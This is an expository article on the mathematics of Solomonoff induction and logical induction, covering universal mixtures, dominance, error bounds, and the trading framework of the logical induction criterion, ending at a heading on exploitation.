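# Solomonoff induction against computable predictors, logical inductors against efficient traders

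## Predicting observations and predicting theorems

Solomonoff induction and logical induction are mathematical theories of how to assign probabilities under uncertainty. Solomonoff induction predicts observations, using the symbols of a sequence so far to give a probability for the next one. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed the idea as a general method of learning from data. Logical induction gives a probability to every mathematical sentence in a formal language, including those nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises these probabilities as proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. Neither is practical, because no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly and the 2016 logical induction algorithm runs far too slowly to be useful. Each is of interest because of a theorem that compares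 it with a whole class of rivals.

Garrabrant and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with an input wire and an output wire, and an observer who knows exactly which program it runs. The observer may be uncertain about the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. They may also be uncertain when they can see the input but have had no time to work through the program. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd.

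Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, since someone has to look to find out which way it fell. The program and its input already determine the digit, so the observer could work it out by thought alone, and uncertainty about it is logical. Practical questions usually involve both kinds. A chess player does not know what the opponent intends, and also does not know whether the position is a forced win, although the rules of chess already determine the answer.

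This division cuts across the older one between induction and deduction. A table in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares those two, matching the axioms of probability with the axioms of logic, Bayes' rule with modus ponens (the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"), and Solomonoff's probability with set theory. The table lists theorems as the results of deduction and has no entry for the probability of a theorem before anyone has proved it. That missing case is logical uncertainty, where the facts are deductive but a reasoner who is short of time has to guess at them from patterns, as with the weather.

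### The problem of logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory deals well with the coin. It cannot even express a doubt about the digit, and the reason takes only a few lines. Call an assignment P of probabilities to sentences *coherent* if it obeys three rules, here in the form that Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives them:

- a trivially true sentence has probability 1;
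- equivalent sentences have equal probabilities;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

Now let φ be any theorem. Because φ has a proof, it is equivalent to a trivially true sentence, so P(φ) = 1. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library as it is of 1+1=2. By the same argument, any sentence that can be refuted gets probability 0. A long enough calculation will either prove or refute "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", so its probability must be 1 or 0, not 1/10.

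The statistician I. J. Good (1950) met this difficulty in his own theory in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Nobody had calculated the millionth figure of π, and a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7 seemed natural to him, at least for betting, but his axioms forced him to reject it. He thought the problem mattered in practice, because applied mathematicians and chess players constantly treat a statement as true when it looks very likely and checking it would take too long. He suggested weakening one axiom so that two propositions need equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. Someone who has not done the calculation could then assign 1/10 without violating the axioms.

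But such a person may also say 9/10. Good's new axiom removes a prohibition without adding a rule to replace it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that all such proposals, which relax the rules until a proof is found, don't specify which probability a reasoner should assign in the meantime.

The best-known argument for coherence makes the problem worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability using the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a reasoner would accept at his or her own odds but that together are certain to lose money. Suppose a reasoner offers to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if a certain sentence is true, and suppose the sentence is a theorem. A bookmaker who has the proof buys the ticket and collects the dollar. The reasoner loses 90 cents in every possible state of the world. The bookmaker needed only one logical fact that the reasoner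 lacked, a point that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A reasoner must therefore know every theorem to be immune to every Dutch book. The 2016 theory of logical induction uses a weaker requirement, immunity to a smaller set of bookmakers.

### Who posed the two problems

Solomonoff treated induction as the problem of extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. In one of his four models, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print it. He warned that his paper contained few rigorous results. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions in 1963–64, by his own account before he knew of Solomonoff's work. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, few people seem to have noticed that work until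 Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. The measure of complexity at the centre of the theory is now usually named after Kolmogorov.

The logical problem has a more scattered history. *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964), published in the same year as Solomonoff's paper, gave the study of coherent probabilities on sentences its formal basis. Yuan attributes to Gaifman a theorem about the *models* of a set of axioms, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. If the axioms have probability 1, an assignment P is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over models such that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in a model drawn at random. Coherent probabilities can therefore express doubt about a sentence that the axioms leave open, since it holds in some models and fails in others, but not about a digit of π, which is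 the same in all of them.

In 1967, Ian Hacking approached the problem from the reasoner's side, using notions of approximate coherence and a weaker Dutch book test. Garrabrant and colleagues ultimately find his methods unsatisfactory but describe their own approach as close to his in spirit. Several writers, including Gaifman and Snir in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), also argued that a reasoner should assign a sentence probability 0 or 1 only if logic settles it.

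By 2016 researchers had proposed many properties that a good method for handling logical uncertainty should have. Garrabrant and colleagues, most of them then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, collected seventeen. They designed their algorithm to be computable and to ensure that nobody can in practice run a Dutch book against it, which are two of the seventeen, and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm fails three of the remaining five, including efficiency, and they call the other two unclear. They also describe the work as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty, which is a good reason to compare the two theories.

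### Strings, measures and complexity

A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, halts after finitely many steps with the correct output. On Solomonoff's side the observations are bits. Write x for a finite string of 0s and 1s, and x0 and x1 for the same string with one more bit. A *measure* μ gives each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. The empty string has probability 1, and the two extensions of any string share out its probability exactly:

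μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1).

A fair coin, for instance, gives every string of n bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ. If μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string x, then the probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x).

A *semimeasure* ν satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) and gives the empty string probability at most 1. Any difference between the two sides of the inequality is the probability that no further bit follows x. Suppose a program prints a 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 1s forever, and on tails it enters an endless loop and prints nothing more. Then ν(1) = 1, ν(11) = 1/2 and ν(10) = 0, and the missing 1/2 is the probability that the program prints nothing after the first bit. A theory that covers all programs cannot leave such cases out, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever print another bit.

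The same obstacle limits how well one can calculate a semimeasure. To estimate the chance that a coin-tossing program prints a string beginning with x, one can run it on more and more sequences of tosses, for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of the runs that have printed x so far. The total never decreases, and it approaches the true value. But some runs that have not yet printed x will do so later and others never will, and no method can tell in general which are which, so one cannot calculate how close the estimate is. A function that one can approximate from below in this way is *lower semicomputable*. The difficulty disappears for a measure, because subtracting the lower estimates for all the other strings of the same length from 1 gives an upper estimate for x.

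The *prefix complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs it. A program is self-delimiting if the computer can tell from the program itself where it ends, so no such program is the beginning of another. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, since "print 0 a million times" is a short program and one million takes only 20 bits to write in binary. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have high complexity. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. For a predictor μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

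K ignores running time. The first million binary digits of π look random, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is low. They are therefore easy to predict for Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited computing power, and hard only for a reasoner with limited time to compute.

### Sentences, proofs and prices

The logical side starts with a *theory*, a set of axioms that a program can list. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the axioms, and a theorem is a sentence with a proof. Since a computer can check each step, it can search through all possible proofs and eventually find every theorem. A *deductive process* carries out such a search day by day. On day n it publishes a finite list D_n of proved sentences, which includes everything from the days before. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest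 two examples. In one, D_n lists all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. In the other, a community of mathematicians submits machine-checked proofs to a database.

*Plausible worlds* formalize what deduction has settled by day n. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels respect "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, and if it makes everything in D_n true. This test is weak because it treats a sentence such as "every number has property F" as a single unit. A plausible world may therefore label that sentence true and "7 has property F" false, until the deductive process publishes the theorem that links them. Another may have the 87,653rd digit of π equal to both 7 and 8. As D_n grows, worlds like these stop being plausible, and no new worlds become plausible. Unlike Gaifman's models, which leave no room for doubt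 about a theorem, plausible worlds allow doubt until the published theorems settle the matter.

A limited reasoner also needs a limit on computing time. A calculation takes *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n. At n = 100, the polynomial n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits. A sequence is *efficiently computable* if a program can produce its nth item in time polynomial in n itself, the number of the day. Writing a sentence down can be far quicker than deciding whether it is true. For n = 100, the sentence "digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7" takes a moment to write, but the obvious way to settle it is to calculate 2¹⁰⁰ digits.

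The reasoner's beliefs take the form of *prices*. A share in the sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and P_n(φ) is the price of that share on day n. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture it as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. They require explicit entries so that the spreadsheet records what the reasoner has actually worked out by a given day. Most people, for example, know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but have to count when the sum has several dozen ones. The definition of a market doesn't require the prices in one column to be coherent, so two equivalent sentences may have different prices on day n, and a theorem may trade at 10 cents.

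Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted mixture M of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. If a computable measure μ generates the bits, the squared distance between M's and μ's probabilities for the next bit, summed over the whole infinite sequence, has an expected value of at most a fixed multiple of K(μ). A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares at each day's prices, and it exploits the market if its possible net worths, calculated each day in every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above.

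## Solomonoff's mixture and its limit on total error

The standard definitions of Solomonoff's predictor M describe it either as the output of a computer that runs random programs or as a weighted average of other predictors. The error limit is easy to prove from the weighted average, while the definition by random programs explains where the weights come from.

### A computer fed with coin tosses

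A *monotone machine* reads bits from an input tape, calculates on a work tape and writes bits to an output tape. It moves only forward on the input and output tapes, so further input can only add to what it has already written. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the probability that the output begins with a given string is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some monotone machine, except perhaps in its value for the empty string. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) restates this older theorem with a small correction.

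A monotone machine U is *universal* if it can imitate all the others. To build such a U, we number the monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each number i a self-delimiting code word. When U reads the code word for i, it processes the rest of its input as T_i would. M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when the coin supplies the input.

To write this as a sum, call an input p *minimal* for x if U has printed x by the time it has read p, but not after any shorter beginning of p. The coin produces a particular input of ℓ(p) bits with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

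M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all inputs p that are minimal for x.

A ten-bit input adds about a thousandth to the total and a thirty-bit input about a billionth, so strings that short programs can print get most of the probability. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reaches the same quantity by counting. It treats all 2^l programs of length l as equally likely and takes the fraction whose output begins with x. This fraction approaches M(x) as l grows. It never falls, because every extension of a program that prints x also prints x.

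### A weighted average of rivals

The second definition is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that approximates ν from below. Each weight is the chance that fair coin tosses spell out that program. A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one self-delimiting program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

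The weight of ν works as a prior probability, which the data then revise. After the string x, M's probability for a 1, written M(1|x), is the average of the predictors' own probabilities for a 1, with each predictor ν weighted in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x). Suppose there were only two predictors, a fair coin with weight 1/32 and a source that prints only 1s with weight 1/1,024. Each 1 that arrives halves the coin's weight relative to the other source's. After five 1s the two weights are equal, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of 3/4. After fifteen, the constant source has 1,024 times the coin's weight, and the probability is above 0.999.

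One of Solomonoff's 1964 models was a mixture over only the computable measures. No program can list exactly those measures, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program computes a measure. Hutter credits Leonid Levin with enlarging the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list. The mixture over this larger class, M, is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages. M is not computable, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

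Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor, meaning that neither gives a string more than a fixed multiple of the other's probability. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that, leaving aside the empty string, the two constructions produce exactly the same set of predictors. In one direction, every input that makes U print anything begins with exactly one code word, so sorting the inputs by code word turns M into a weighted sum of the output distributions of T₁, T₂, T₃ and the rest, which include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. In the other direction, they start from any lower semicomputable weights and build a universal machine whose code words have exactly those probabilities. The formula with weights 2^(−K(ν)) is thus the output distribution of some universal machine, though not necessarily of the machine that defines K.

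Running deterministic programs on random input can yield an average over probabilistic sources. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) explains this by noting that a probabilistic source is already an average of deterministic ones. U's random input supplies both the program and the coin tosses it uses, and once the tosses are fixed, the program's output is fixed too.

### Dominance and logarithmic loss

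No term in the mixture is negative. Dropping all of them except one gives, for every string x and every ν in the class,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

This property is called dominance, and everything else in the theory of M's errors follows from it. If K(ν) = 20, M assigns every string, however long, at least 1/1,048,576 of the probability that ν assigns it.

A factor of a million sounds like a poor guarantee until one measures predictions by *logarithmic loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came loses −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 1/2, about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and about 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The probabilities for successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to −log₂ ν(x). Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality gives

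−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

On any string, M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most K(ν) bits. With K(ν) = 20 and a string of a million bits, the excess averages at most 0.00002 bits per prediction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves a bound of this form for mixtures in general and treats it as a limit on *regret*, the extra loss compared with a rival. The bound holds wherever the string came from, even if an opponent chooses each bit after seeing M's prediction.

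The bound is weak, however, against a rival that has the data built in. A predictor that stores a million random bits and recites them loses nothing on that string, but its complexity is about a million bits, so the bound allows M to lose about a million bits, as much as it would by assigning probability 1/2 to every bit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a sharper bound for a version of Solomonoff induction with an *oracle*, a source of answers to questions that no program can settle. This version's regret against any predictor is at most that predictor's algorithmic mutual information with the data, roughly the number of bits that knowing the predictor saves in describing the data. A rival can therefore beat it substantially only if the rival already contains information about the particular data.

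Other weights would also give dominance, but Hutter shows that no simple alternative to 2^(−K(ν)) is much better. If a short program can approximate another set of weights from below, and those weights give a source μ the weight 2^(−15), then K(μ) is at most 15 plus a constant that accounts for the short program. The alternative can't improve the limit for any source by more than that constant.

### From dominance to total error

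Suppose a computable measure μ generates the bits. Low regret against μ then implies that M's probabilities are close to the true ones. The argument uses natural logarithms, so a factor of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts from bits.

Dominance with ν = μ gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 for every string x. The average of the left side over all strings of n bits, weighted by their true probabilities μ(x), is the *relative entropy* D_n, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since every value in the average is at most K(μ) ln 2, D_n is also at most K(μ) ln 2 for every n.

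The chain rule splits D_n into single predictions. Since μ(x) and M(x) are both products of next-bit probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. Write d_t for the relative entropy of the prediction at step t:

d_t = Σ μ(a|past) · ln( μ(a|past) / M(a|past) ), summed over the two possible bits a.

Then D_n is the expected value of d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* does the same calculation for alphabets with more than two symbols.

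What remains is to replace relative entropy with an ordinary distance. Let s_t be the squared error at step t, added up over both symbols:

s_t = (M(0|past) − μ(0|past))² + (M(1|past) − μ(1|past))².

The claim is that s_t ≤ d_t. Suppose first that M's two probabilities add up to 1, with M giving probability q to a 1 while the true probability is p. Both s_t and d_t are zero when q = p. As q moves away from p, s_t = 2(q − p)² grows at the rate 4|q − p|, and d_t grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, d_t grows at least as fast as s_t and stays at least as large. M's two probabilities actually add up to less than 1, because some programs print nothing further. Differentiating d_t − s_t shows that raising either probability reduces it. The difference is therefore larger than it would be if the probabilities were raised to add up to 1, so the inequality still holds.

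Putting the pieces together and letting n grow without limit gives

E[s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where E is the expected value when μ generates the sequence. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, states it with an added constant, which is needed when M comes from a fixed universal machine instead of from the formula with exact weights.

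A sum of non-negative numbers can be finite only if the numbers tend to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The exceptions can include sequences that are random with respect to μ by the usual algorithmic definition. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) points out that M may keep oscillating around the true probabilities on such a sequence.

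The chain rule also applies to blocks of bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses the block version to show that M extrapolates well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it. If K(μ) = 20, the relative entropies of the first 1,000 block predictions add up to at most 20 bits, an average of at most 0.02 bits per block.

### A source of twenty bits

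If a source μ has K(μ) = 20, and we ignore the machine constant, the total error is at most 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9, even over an infinite sequence.

This limits the number of bad predictions. If M's probability for either bit is off by more than 0.1, then s_t is more than 0.01, so the expected number of such steps is at most 13.86/0.01, or about 1,390. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 138,600 steps. *Normalised* M rescales the two probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Hutter notes in the 2000 paper that the error limit holds for this version too. Its errors on the two bits are equal in size, so an error above 0.1 makes s_t more than 0.02, and the limit on the expected number of such steps falls to about 690.

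Even when the expected total error is small, there can be a small chance of a very bad run. A general inequality guarantees only that the probability of more than 138,600 steps with an error above 0.1 is at most 1%. Hutter gives a much sharper bound using the squared Hellinger distance, a related measure that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The probability that the total of this distance over all steps exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). With c = 10, the probability of a total above 23.9 is below 0.7%. The squared error s_t is never more than four times this distance, so the probability of more than about 9,550 steps with an error above 0.1 is also below 0.7%.

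Now suppose the forecaster must name the next bit. If μ is a coin that lands tails one time in ten, someone who knows this always says heads and makes about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 tosses. Hutter's 2000 paper limits the extra mistakes of a forecaster who always names the bit to which M gives the higher probability. If the informed forecaster expects E mistakes, the excess is at most H + √(4EH + H²), where H is the limit on relative entropy, here 13.9. The excess is therefore at most about 250 mistakes in 10,000 tosses, and about 2,370 in a million tosses, where the informed forecaster makes about 100,000 mistakes. This maximum grows with the number of tosses but becomes a smaller share of the total mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives its order of growth as √E.

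### Sequences without chance

The argument is much shorter when the source is deterministic. Let α be a computable infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π, and let μ assign probability 1 to every finite prefix of α. By dominance, M's probability for the first n bits of α never falls below 2^(−K(μ)). This probability falls by at least half each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less. If K(μ) = 20, this can happen at most 20 times.

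A single line limits the errors of every size. Write m_t for the probability that M gives to the correct bit at step t. Since 1 − z ≤ −ln z for any z between 0 and 1,

Σ (1 − m_t) ≤ −Σ ln m_t ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

For a deterministic source, the sum contains the errors themselves rather than their squares. If K(μ) = 20, at most 138 steps can have an error above 0.1. For a source that involves chance, the expected number of such steps is at most 1,390.

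No prediction method can do much better on all sequences of this complexity. There are 2²⁰ sequences that begin with an arbitrary block of 20 bits and continue with 0s forever, and any rule for guessing bits gets all of the first 20 wrong on one of them. That sequence's complexity is only slightly above 20, since a program for it needs only the block, a way to mark where the block ends, and an instruction to print 0s.

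### When the errors fall

The limit on M's total error does not restrict how late the errors can occur. A source might print 0s up to step N and 1s from then on, where N is 10 to the power of a billion. N is easy to describe, so the source has low complexity and the limit on M's total error is small. At any realistic speed, reaching step N would take longer than the age of the universe, yet M still makes a serious error there. Chernov and colleagues say that the universality of M rules out useful statements about its accuracy at a particular step. For a simpler family of sources, such as coins with an unknown bias, the typical error after n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

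Hutter shows that after a sequence of n 1s, M gives a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, that the next bit is a 0. For most n this is at most 1/n, but it rises sharply when n has a short description. If each 1 stands for a sunrise, M therefore gives a higher probability to a failure on day 2²⁰ than on a day whose number is about as large but has no short description. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, citing the software failures that people anticipated for 1 January 2000. The jumps cannot be too large or too frequent, because the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

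A forecaster who has already seen some data can get a better limit on what is still to come. Let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when it receives the observed string x as extra input. Chernov and colleagues prove that, once x has appeared, the expected squared error over the rest of the sequence is at most

(K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2,

plus a machine constant, where n is the length of x. Their example is a sequence whose symbols are whole pictures, all identical. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour each can have a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the original limit allows millions of errors. After one picture, x contains everything there is to know about the source. K(μ|x) is then close to zero, and the new limit allows only a small constant total.

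### Sources outside the class, and the choice of machine

The limit on total error assumes that μ is computable. Hutter thinks this is hardly a restriction, because an uncomputable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines can carry out every effective calculation. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. Some clearly defined sequences are uncomputable, such as the list of which programs eventually halt.

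The logarithmic-loss inequality does not need the assumption that μ is computable, so it also limits M's error for some sources outside the class. If a coin's probability of heads is an uncomputable number, no program calculates the true μ. But Laplace's rule, which gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, is computable. The relative entropy between the true source and Laplace's rule grows only like half the natural logarithm of n, so going from a thousand tosses to a million adds about 3.5. M's relative entropy exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the rule's complexity times ln 2. M therefore predicts such a coin about as well as Laplace's rule does, although its total relative entropy is no longer finite.

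Patterns that determine only some of the bits are harder to learn. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it and nothing constrains the others. A forecaster who noticed the pattern could predict half the sequence perfectly. According to Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary M can fail to learn even a simple regularity of this kind, while normalised M learns all computable ones. Dominance does not prevent the failure because it only limits how much more M can lose in total than a rival that gives probabilities for every bit, and M may offset its losses on the repeated bits with gains on the unconstrained ones.

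The complexity K(μ) is also uncomputable. Any program for μ gives an upper limit on K(μ), and therefore a valid limit on the total error, but no general method can confirm that the program is the shortest. K also depends on the universal machine. If translating from one machine to another takes a program of 1,000 bits, a source with complexity 20 on the first may have complexity 1,020 on the second, which raises the limit from 13.9 to about 707. Hutter accepts that this can make predictions from short strings arbitrary, and suggests lengthening the string by putting existing scientific knowledge before the data. Sterkenburg is less reassured, since for any particular sequence, the ratio between the probabilities that two choices of M give it can be arbitrarily large.

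Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026) studies such an average in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, for the different purpose of learning from a collection of separate sequences. Young proves that a weighted mixture of all the universal mixtures is again a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture has this form. Averaging over machines therefore gives the same set of predictors.

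### Substitutes for M

The proof of the error limit used only M's dominance, so any semimeasure that dominates the whole class has a similar limit, with its own constants. Such semimeasures need not be mixtures of the kind that defines M, as Wood and colleagues showed in 2011. They took a universally dominant semimeasure, reset the probabilities of the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each, and halved the probability of every longer string. The result still dominates the whole class, with constants half as large. But it assigns probability 1 to a first bit being printed, which a universal mixture cannot do because it gives some weight to programs that print nothing. Young restates the result as saying that some machines are optimal, meaning that their output distribution dominates all others, but cannot imitate every other machine.

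Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why M predicts well, because dominance is enough to prove that it does, and dominance does not depend on how one represents M. Writers often present M as a justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, because short programs contribute most to M when the input bits come from a fair coin. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the same class of predictors results from any computable distribution over the input bits that gives no single infinite input positive probability. With a biased coin, for example, an input's length alone no longer determines its contribution.

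A predictor that is close to M on average can still have a large total error on some sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose relative entropy from the universal mixture is at most a small number η of bits. Their motivating example is a neural network, which training brings close to an ideal mixture but never all the way. Their mixture covers measures but not semimeasures, so its next-bit probabilities add up to 1. They prove that ρ's total squared error on a source μ is at most of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)). For infinitely many sources, some ρ within the permitted distance has an error that large.

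A numerical example illustrates their construction. Suppose μ prints a single fixed sequence and has weight 2^(−20) in the mixture, and the sequence's first few bits, y, also have probability 2^(−20) under the mixture. Let ρ match the mixture's predictions except at the 1,048 steps that follow y along this sequence, where ρ gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Each change adds at most one bit of relative entropy, but only when a sequence drawn from the mixture begins with y, which happens about once in a million draws. Together, the changes therefore add less than 0.001 bits. If μ is the actual source, however, all 1,048 changes apply, and each adds a squared error of 1/2. The total error is at least 524, compared with a limit of 13.9 for the exact mixture. Li and Teng's upper bound for these values is about 1,170.

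This ρ still dominates μ, but the factor falls from 2^(−20) to 2^(−1,068), because the altered steps multiply the probability ρ gives to μ's sequence by 2^(−1,048). A tiny relative entropy from the mixture does not prevent this drop, because relative entropy averages over sequences drawn from the mixture, and hardly any of those come from μ.

The same averaging keeps the added error small for a typical source. Li and Teng prove that if the source is drawn at random according to the mixture's weights, ρ's expected total error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 when η = 0.001. If the source is drawn according to different weights, and no source is more than C times as likely under the new weights as under the old, the excess is at most of the order of log C + Cη. Changing the universal machine changes the weights in this way, and C can then grow exponentially with the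 length of the translator between the two machines. A translator that adds a fixed number of bits to the exact mixture's error limit can therefore multiply an approximation error by a factor exponential in its length.

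## Traders and the logical induction criterion

The bound on M's total error follows from an inequality between probabilities, whereas the logical induction criterion is defined in terms of trading profits. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market maker who must buy or sell shares in any sentence at the day's listed price, in whatever quantity a customer wants. A market meets the criterion if no customer of a certain kind can make unlimited profits at the market maker's expense.

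### A day's trade

On day n the price list gives each sentence a price between $0 and $1. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence and sells three of the second and one of the third. The purchase costs $3.60 and the sales bring in $1.13, so the trader pays $2.47. Traders may sell shares they do not own, but they owe a dollar per share if the sentence is true.

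The value of this position depends on what the deductive process has published. Once it has published 1+1=2, every plausible world makes the first sentence true and the second false. The trader's four shares of the first are then worth $4, and it owes nothing on the three shares of the second that it sold. It owes a dollar if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so it is 53 cents ahead in that case and $1.53 ahead if the conjecture is false.

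In general, a trade on day n has the form

T_n = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − P_n(φ₁)) + … + ξ_k · (φ_k − P_n(φ_k)),

where ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ that the trader buys, with a negative number for a sale. Each bracket stands for one share bought at the day's price. To value the trade in a particular world, replace each φ by 1 if that world makes it true and by 0 if not. Replacing each φ by its price instead makes every bracket zero, so a trade neither gains nor loses at the prices of the day on which it takes place.

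The coefficients ξ can be formulas that use the prices of that day and earlier days. In one of the paper's examples, a trader trades a sentence φ against its double negation, "not not φ". The coefficient of φ is the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ, and the coefficient of "not not φ" is the negative of that. If φ is 10 cents cheaper, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel and the trader keeps a tenth of 10 cents, or 1 cent. In general, the trader earns d² dollars from a price gap of d dollars, whether or not φ is true.

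A trader is a sequence of these formulas, one for each day. The program that writes them receives only the day number. Each formula uses symbols for the day's prices, and the actual prices replace the symbols afterwards.

### Why the coefficients must be continuous

LIA, the algorithm that satisfies the criterion, sets each day's prices after examining the traders' formulas. This order lets it look for prices that clear the market, meaning that the traders taken together want to buy only at a full dollar and sell only at zero. Neither trade can profit in any world.

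Such prices need not exist if a trader's behaviour can change abruptly as the price changes. For example, a trader might buy one share of φ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share whenever it is 50 cents or more. Whatever price the market maker chooses, this trader stands to gain at least 50 cents in some world. A sentence that refers to its own price can make the trader right every time.

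Garrabrant and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp. The trader buys nothing at the threshold, and the amount it buys rises linearly as the price falls, reaching one share at a chosen distance below. With a threshold of 50 cents and a ramp 1 cent wide, the trader buys half a share at 49.5 cents and a whole share at 49 cents or less. If it also sells above 50 cents on a matching ramp, its demand falls steadily from one share at 49 cents to minus one share at 51 cents. The market clears at 50 cents, where demand is zero.

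The same reasoning works for any trader whose demand for a single sentence varies continuously with the price. If the trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If it buys at every price, it cannot gain when the price is one dollar, and if it sells at every price, it cannot gain when the price is zero.

The prices of several sentences must be found together, because a trader's demand for one sentence can depend on the price of another, as it does for the trader that compares φ with "not not φ". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, note that finding such prices takes Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence, and each point in it is a list of prices.

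To guarantee continuity, the 2016 definition allows formulas to use only prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact list somewhat arbitrary. The restriction limits traders little, because a ramp can be as steep as one likes provided it has some width. In effect, a trader can use prices only to a finite number of decimal places.

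### Exploitation

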